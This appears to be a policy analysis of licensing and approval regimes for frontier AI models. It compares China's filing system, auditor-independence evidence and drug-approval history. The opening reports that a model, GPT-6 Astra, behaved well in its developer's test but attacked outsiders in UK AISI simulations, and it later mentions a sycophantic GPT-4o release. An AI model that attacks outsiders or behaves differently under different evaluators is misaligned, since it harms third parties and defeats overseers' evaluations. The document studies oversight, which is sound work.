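GPT-6 Astra behaved well in OpenAI's own test but attacked outsiders in UK AISI's simulations. Its case illustrates the difference between the last two rows. An agency with the power to block releases would have had to argue that this evidence justified stopping the model's release, whereas under a licence OpenAI would have had to show that the attacks didn't matter.

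Congress hasn't enacted any of these proposals. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

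### China's filing system

China checks many generative AI services before the public can use them. Since August 2023, firms have had to complete a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most public chatbots. The process works much like a licence in practice, though officially it is only a filing.

1. The firm checks its training data, compiles a list of banned keywords and tests the model's answers.
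2. It sends its assessment and test questions to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and gives officials access to the model.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model itself.
4. If the model passes, the national office carries out its own review and adds the service to a public list.

A firm that builds an app on a model that has already passed can use a simpler local registration.

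The pass marks come from TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee published in February 2024. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

| What the test checks | Questions the firm must prepare | Questions in the sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
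| Whether it answers permitted questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third test stops a firm from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. It includes questions about China's political system, culture and history.

The main question bank covers 31 risks. Some, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, would concern regulators anywhere. Others are political, including calls to overthrow the socialist system and content that damages the country's image. A service can therefore fail because it criticises the government. The document also tells developers to watch for models that could help make biological weapons or copy themselves, but it sets no pass mark for either danger.

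By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, 238 of them that year. The total had passed 600 by November 2025. The regulator doesn't publish the number of failures, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate. An employee of an AI firm in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that the firm's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and the process took months.

China's experience suggests that a government can check hundreds of services without stopping an industry, since DeepSeek and Alibaba have continued to release leading models. But a service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That limit may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but it would be far too lenient for help with a biological weapon. The rules also exempt models that a firm hasn't offered to the public, so they wouldn't cover dangerous internal experiments.

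A law that covered only weapons, hacking and loss of control would give officials less opportunity to censor opinions, but they could still use it unfairly. In August 2026, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the Trump administration's treatment of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI was unpredictable and that its standards were opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes several protections, including equal treatment of similar models and a fast appeal to a court.

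### Who should choose and pay the checker?

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some of them had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the selected plants, the researchers made several changes:

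- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the problem had been their incentives more than their skill.

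The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the results can't show how much was due to random assignment alone.

The lesson about incentives applies to AI. Under the White House accord and the Illinois law, each developer chooses its own auditor, as the factories did. Developers would also choose their own under Ball's proposal. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

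Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign at random, but few groups can test a frontier model, and a specialist in biological weapons may know little about hacking. The engineers could check an auditor's work by measuring the same chimney against a numerical limit. AI has no such agreed limit, and two good evaluators can get different results from the same model, as OpenAI and UK AISI did with Astra. A second team could still rerun a sample of the tests to check whether the first team reported its results honestly.

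The choice of evaluator matters most if officials must rely on the evaluator's conclusions. Under one of Anthropic's options, an agency couldn't use its own risk assessment as grounds for blocking a model. It could act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant danger, or if it could show that the evaluation was missing or inadequate. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions. But if the evaluator wrongly called a model safe after a proper review, the agency would have to accept the mistake.

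### What drug approval prevented and what it cost

Supporters of AI approval often compare it to drug approval. The best-known success of drug approval involved thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries prescribed to pregnant women around 1960. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) repeatedly asked the manufacturer for more evidence and never approved the drug.

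Americans weren't completely protected. The company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical testing, which needed no approval at the time, and at least 17 American babies had birth defects as a result. A rule that covered only the public release of AI models would have a similar gap, because staff and selected partners may use a model before it is released publicly.

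Congress responded in 1962 by making companies prove that new drugs worked and tightening control of clinical trials. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half afterward, and concluded that the law had cost patients more than it saved them. Other researchers have replied that the number also fell in countries that hadn't changed their laws.

A later reform provides better evidence on delay. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to meet deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 were lost, even if faster reviews were to blame for every dangerous drug that companies later withdrew.

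But deadlines may pressure reviewers into missing safety problems. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data, but Carpenter and other colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2012. An AI agency with 45 days to examine a model could face the same pressure. A strict deadline might only make it guess, whereas more staff would help it finish sooner.

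Drug regulators also have an incentive to be too cautious. A patient harmed by an approved drug may appear on the news, whereas someone who dies waiting for a useful drug usually never learns that it could have helped. Officials who approve AI models would have the same incentive. If they delayed a model that finds security flaws, nobody could identify the hospital it might have protected.

### How long would firms have to wait?

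A 45-day review can delay a release by less than 45 days if it overlaps with the firm's own testing. If officials had received Mythos Preview when Anthropic's staff began their six weeks of internal use, they could have done most of a 45-day review while Anthropic ran its own tests.

Later updates would be harder to fit into an approval process. OpenAI released new or updated GPT-6 models almost monthly in autumn 2026, so a separate 45-day review for each would have meant almost continuous reviews. The agency could instead review only models that were much more capable or had weaker safeguards. Anthropic would use the same test to decide when a developer must publish a new system card. The agency would also need to exempt urgent fixes. Without that exemption, OpenAI could have been forced to leave the sycophantic version of GPT-4o running while officials examined its replacement.

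Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. A rule for every American developer would reduce the disadvantage of delaying, but it wouldn't bind a developer that released a model only abroad, so the concern about foreign competitors remains.

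### What about small developers and open models?

The cost of an approval process would burden start-ups most, so most of the American proposals exempt smaller firms. Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The spending test matters because a firm could build a dangerous model before it had anything to sell.

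The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would place outside evaluators inside leading developers, also bases its coverage on research spending. Representative Franklin, a supporter, says it applies only to a "handful of companies", according to Capitol Releases. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds free them from extra burdens. Even an exempt start-up may have to wait if it builds its product on a model that needs approval.

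Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated. Ball expects the cost of any given AI capability to fall about tenfold within a year, so a rule written for the largest firms could soon cover much smaller ones. Ball would instead regulate the leading firms as organisations, including their internal models and research practices. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. Such thresholds would stay relevant as costs fell, but they depend on reliable tests of dangerous abilities.

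Approval would be most valuable for open models, but it would also restrict them most. Users can remove an open model's filters, so an agency would have to judge the model as if it had none, and would refuse some models that it would allow if they were closed. Those refusals would hurt researchers and small companies, so the agency should exempt weaker open models. The agency also couldn't stop Americans from downloading a model that a foreign developer had published without approval.

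### Do officials know enough?

Officials know less than developers about frontier models, but they don't need to know how to design a model to judge whether a firm has tested it properly. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, argue that regulators are better placed to assess a company's practices than to prescribe those practices in detail. They recommend starting with broad principles and close supervision, then adding specific rules as knowledge improves. They also want governments to build expertise urgently, because broad principles are more expensive to enforce than specific rules.

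UK AISI's work on Astra shows that a government can hire people with the necessary skills, but the EU's evaluation unit is still small. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that most of the institutions the American proposals depend on don't exist yet.

Funding the agency would probably be easier than hiring its staff. If five developers each paid a fee of $40 million a year, which the largest could easily afford, the agency would have $200 million. The law should set the fee so that developers couldn't threaten to withhold it after a bad result. In hiring, the agency would have to compete with the developers for the same people.

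Those people might also sympathise with their former employers or still own shares in them. Ball suggests requiring the private regulators' staff to sell such shares and barring people who recently worked in the industry from the regulators' boards. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

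### Would approval protect the leading firms?

Some critics are suspicious of Amodei's plan because Anthropic could benefit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the plan met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

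Parts of the plan would burden Anthropic more than a firm trying to shut out competitors would want. The government could stop its training runs and outsiders would work inside its offices, while start-ups below the thresholds would be free to continue. It could also still be sued after following the rules. But Anthropic would gain if the final law made Anthropic's testing methods the standard for everyone. Legislators can reduce that risk by letting independent scientists and smaller developers challenge the standards before they take effect.

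### When approval gives false assurance

Approval can make people trust a product too much. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the drug in 2004 after a long trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The trials before approval had been too small and short to settle the question. AI tests have the same weakness when harms appear only over time or among many users, so an approved model would still need monitoring.

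An approval system can also turn into self-regulation if the regulator relies on the company's staff. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Regulators didn't fully understand a new flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Amodei has compared his proposed tests to those for aircraft, and an AI agency would face the same temptation to rely on the developer's experts.

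Liability is especially useful when approval fails in this way. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx, even though the FDA had approved the drug. Anthropic's framework would likewise leave developers open to lawsuits even if they had complied with the rules. Under Ball's proposal, people hurt by a user's misuse of a certified model generally couldn't sue the developer, even if the certifier had missed an obvious danger. Ball would allow a compromise that ends this protection above some level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Victims of the largest disasters could then sue, but the developer is least likely to be able to pay in those cases.
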